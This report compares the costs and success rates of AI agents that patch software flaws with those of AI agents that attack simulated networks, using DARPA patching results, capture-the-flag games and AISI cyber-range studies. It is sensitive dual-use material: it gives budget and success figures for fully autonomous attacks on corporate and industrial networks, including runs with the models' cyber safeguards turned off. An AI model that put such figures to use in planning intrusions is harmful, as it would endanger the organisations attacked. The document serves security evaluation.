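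Each agent received the source code and an input that caused the crash, and could spend up to $5 per flaw. Atlantis runs four groups of agents at once and got $5 for each group, or $20 per flaw. The table shows the three 2025 systems and the best agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| System | Model | Stopped the original crash | Also stopped related crashes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
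| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | Both of the above | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

To count as correct, a patch also had to pass the project's tests, and the patched program had to produce the same output on harmless inputs as it would with a reference repair. A manual review found that about 7% of the Atlantis and Codex patches that met this standard still left part of the flaw in place.

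The related crashes came from two ten-minute fuzzing runs for each flaw. Between 14% and 23% of the patches that stopped the original crash failed to stop a related one. This method is a little closer to testing patches against an opponent than the 2025 final was, but the fuzzers searched the flawed program rather than the patched one. An attacker who studied the patches would probably get past more of them.

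With the same model, Buttercup and RoboDuck did much worse than Codex. Buttercup failed to find the relevant code in 23.5% of the tasks, and RoboDuck ended its run whenever it could not apply a patch. Some of Atlantis's agents were built for weaker models and follow fixed procedures, and one can change only a single function per patch. None of the three systems used up its budget on more than 12% of the flaws, so their designs probably limited them more than their budgets did.

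The general-purpose agents have improved quickly. Team Atlanta tested ten newer combinations of agent and model on the 63 planted flaws from the 2025 final. In the earlier laboratory test, Claude Code with a February 2025 model fixed 33. The best combinations available in February 2026 fixed about 45, and the weakest fixed about 36. The share of patches that passed the automatic checks but were wrong fell from 38% to about 20% for the best combinations. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them mean little, but a gain of about 12 flaws in a year is too large to ignore.

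### A larger budget for patching

Shen and colleagues also raised the spending limit on the same tasks, which neither DARPA contest did. They gave three of the general-purpose agents up to $25 per flaw and recorded the state of each patch after every $5 spent.

| Agent and model | Reached the $5 limit | Correct at $5 | Best result up to $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.6% | 59.2% | 61.5% |
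| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.9% | 56.8% | 58.2% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.6% | 44.1% | 46.4% |

Raising the budget increased success only slightly. Codex reached its $5 limit on 14 of the 213 flaws. Raising the limit to $15 let it fix about five more, and raising it again to $25 added none. The 14 unfinished attempts could have used at most another $10 each, or $140 in total, so each extra repair cost at most about $28. That is more than the average of about $6 per correct patch across all 11 agents in the main test, but still cheap compared with an engineer's time.

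The $5 limit constrained the work on a few flaws and had no effect on most of the others. Raising a limit that an agent seldom reaches does not show what would happen if the agent spent more. An agent normally stops once the crash is gone and the program still builds, and it gets no signal if the repair is wrong. Codex eliminated 97% of the crashes, so it usually had little reason to continue.

One way to spend the extra money is to generate several patches and choose among them. Team Atlanta tried this by having different agents patch the same flaw and another agent pick the best patch. This usually worked better than relying on any single agent. Three candidates gave the best average result. Adding more did not reliably help, though each one cost about as much as the last, so the returns on this spending seem to diminish early, at least with these methods.

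These tests measure only part of the defender's costs. The agents did not have to find the flaws, and the $6 average covers neither human review nor installation.

### Attack and defense in the same game

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports a more direct comparison, based on 23 games of capture the flag between two teams of AI agents. Every team both attacked and defended, which gave 46 attempts at each job:

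| Outcome | Share | Number out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the rival's machine | 28.3% | 13 |
| Defender detected a vulnerability | 60.9% | 28 |
| Defender patched a vulnerability | 54.3% | 25 |

The defenders patched a vulnerability almost twice as often as the attackers broke in. With only 46 attempts, each rate has a margin of error of 13 or 14 percentage points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

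The lead also depends on what counts as a successful defense. A team can patch one vulnerability and still be compromised through another, or close a vulnerability by breaking the service. The pattern changed when a defender had to both keep its services running and stop every attack.

The opposite measure, the share of machines that nobody broke into, overstates how well the defenders did. Attackers failed to break into 33 of the 46 machines, but defenders patched only 25, so at least eight of the machines that attackers failed to break into had no patch. As with the idle system in 2016, some of the defenders' success came from weak attacks.

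The most common final score was a 200–200 draw, in which neither team captured anything and both kept all their services running. Only 11 games had a winner, and attacks decided three of them. Points lost when services stopped working presumably decided the other eight. Several attackers got in but failed to collect the secret file that would have earned points. If they had collected it, attacks would have decided nine games.

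Both teams in a game faced the same task, so the contest was fair to the teams, but it was less even between attack and defense. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which uses the same kind of game, gives the defending agent the administrator's password to its own machine and instructions for checking whether the service is still running. An attacker has to start from outside. This is realistic, since owners control their own computers, but the two sides do not have matched information. The success rates also do not show how much each side spent.

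*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) assigns dollar values to finding, exploiting and patching flaws in real systems. It uses the same software for all three tasks, which removes one of the main problems with comparing results from separate tests. But the offense-defense balance depends on what agents spend, which can be very different from the bounty a company puts on a report. If one agent spends $20 on model calls to earn a $10,000 bounty and another spends $200 on a flaw worth $500, the first job has 20 times the bounty of the second but a tenth of the cost.

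### A larger budget for attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for testing. In one study, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to fully control and an industrial control system that takes seven. It varied the number of tokens the models could use and recorded how many steps they completed.

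Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. The operator needed no special skill to get this improvement.

The relationship was log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps:

steps = s + g × log10(tokens / 10 million)

Here, s is the number of steps completed with 10 million tokens, and g is the number added by each tenfold increase in tokens. For example, a model that completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and gains 59% completes 15.9 with 100 million. If the trend continued, it would complete 21.8 with a billion.

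The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's cost for a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 as about $85. At that price, an attacker would pay about $77 for the first 5.9 extra steps in the example and $765 for the next 5.9.

The same run cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model that performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on the corporate network, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An $85 budget therefore pays for one run with Opus or 71 with DeepSeek, and which is better depends on how much weaker the cheaper model is. Two attackers with equal budgets could get quite different results by choosing different models, as could the 2025 finalists.

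Comparing these results with the patching tests doesn't show that attackers gain more from extra money. The dollar amounts are similar, about $8.50 to $85 for an attack and $5 to $25 for a patch, but the tasks and feedback are very different. An attacker can tell that work remains if it hasn't reached the next machine, while a patching agent usually treats a repair as finished once it stops the crash. Better tests for patches might make extra money more useful to defenders too.

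AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the models were not penalized for setting off alerts. The results therefore show how an attacker's progress changes with its budget when nobody responds.

### The $168 attack

In December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy. Unlike the 32-step network, it had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures for three OpenAI models:

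| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

AISI did not test different spending limits here, but the median cost of a run gives a rough estimate of their effect, assuming the model would have worked the same way under a limit. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost less than $168, so a $168 limit would have cut its success rate from 100% to about 50%. A $50 limit might have allowed only one run in 12 to finish.

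Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict cyberattacks in the public versions of the models. A setup error gave the models more starting access than intended, and nobody has measured how much that lowered the cost. There were also no active defenders, which matters more the longer an attack takes. If, purely for illustration, a security team had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour, then:

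P(noticed within t hours) = 1 − 0.95^t

The chance would be about 24% for the fastest run, 55% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and 89% for GPT-6 Astra's median run. Under those conditions, GPT-6.2 Astra's speed could be worth more to an attacker than the $261 it saves.

The two sides did not have equal money, time or information. The defenders did all their work before the attack and could not respond during it. At $100 per hour, one specialist working full time for five months would cost around $87,000, more than 500 times the cost of the median attack. That ratio does not measure the offense-defense balance, because much of the work went into building the network itself and a real company could use the same security design for years. AISI also did not test whether another $10,000 of defensive work would have kept the models out.

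AISI's $168 and the $152 that DARPA reported for each successful task in 2025 cover very different amounts of work. A task in DARPA's figure can be as small as a correct verdict on a bug report, while AISI's figure covers an entire attack on a company network.

### Why 2025 prices say little about late 2026

The price of a cyberattack or a repair depends on which models are available, and the available models have changed a great deal since the 2025 final. On the 32-step network, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the same attack would take a person 20 hours.

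The price of an attack can also go from nonexistent to low with a change of model. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed the 32-step network but never solved Zero Energy, so AISI's test gave no price for an attack with that model. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the price was $168. Nobody could have predicted that from the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts.

The security company Irregular found a similar jump in tests on real software and hardware, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. Successful runs also cost less with GPT-6 Astra, even though the two models had the same price per token.

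Estimates of the overall pace have been changing too. AISI tracks the length of security task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete 80% of the time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and later models beat that trend as well. About 17 months passed between the start of the 2025 final and the Zero Energy results. Over that time, the two rates imply:

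eight-month doubling: 2^(17/8) ≈ 4.4 times

4.7-month doubling: 2^(17/4.7) ≈ 12 times

These are increases in the length of task a model can handle with a fixed number of tokens, not reductions in price, but they could still lower costs. A system that had to split a job into many small steps in 2025, and pay to check each one, might complete it in a single run by late 2026. Adjusting the 2025 costs only for changes in token prices would miss most of this saving.

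Repair has also improved, with correct patches rising from 33 to about 45, so old cost figures for defense are no more reliable than those for attack. The two costs may have fallen at different rates. To measure the change, researchers would need to run attackers and defenders with the same new models on the same software, at several budgets, and record what each side spent.
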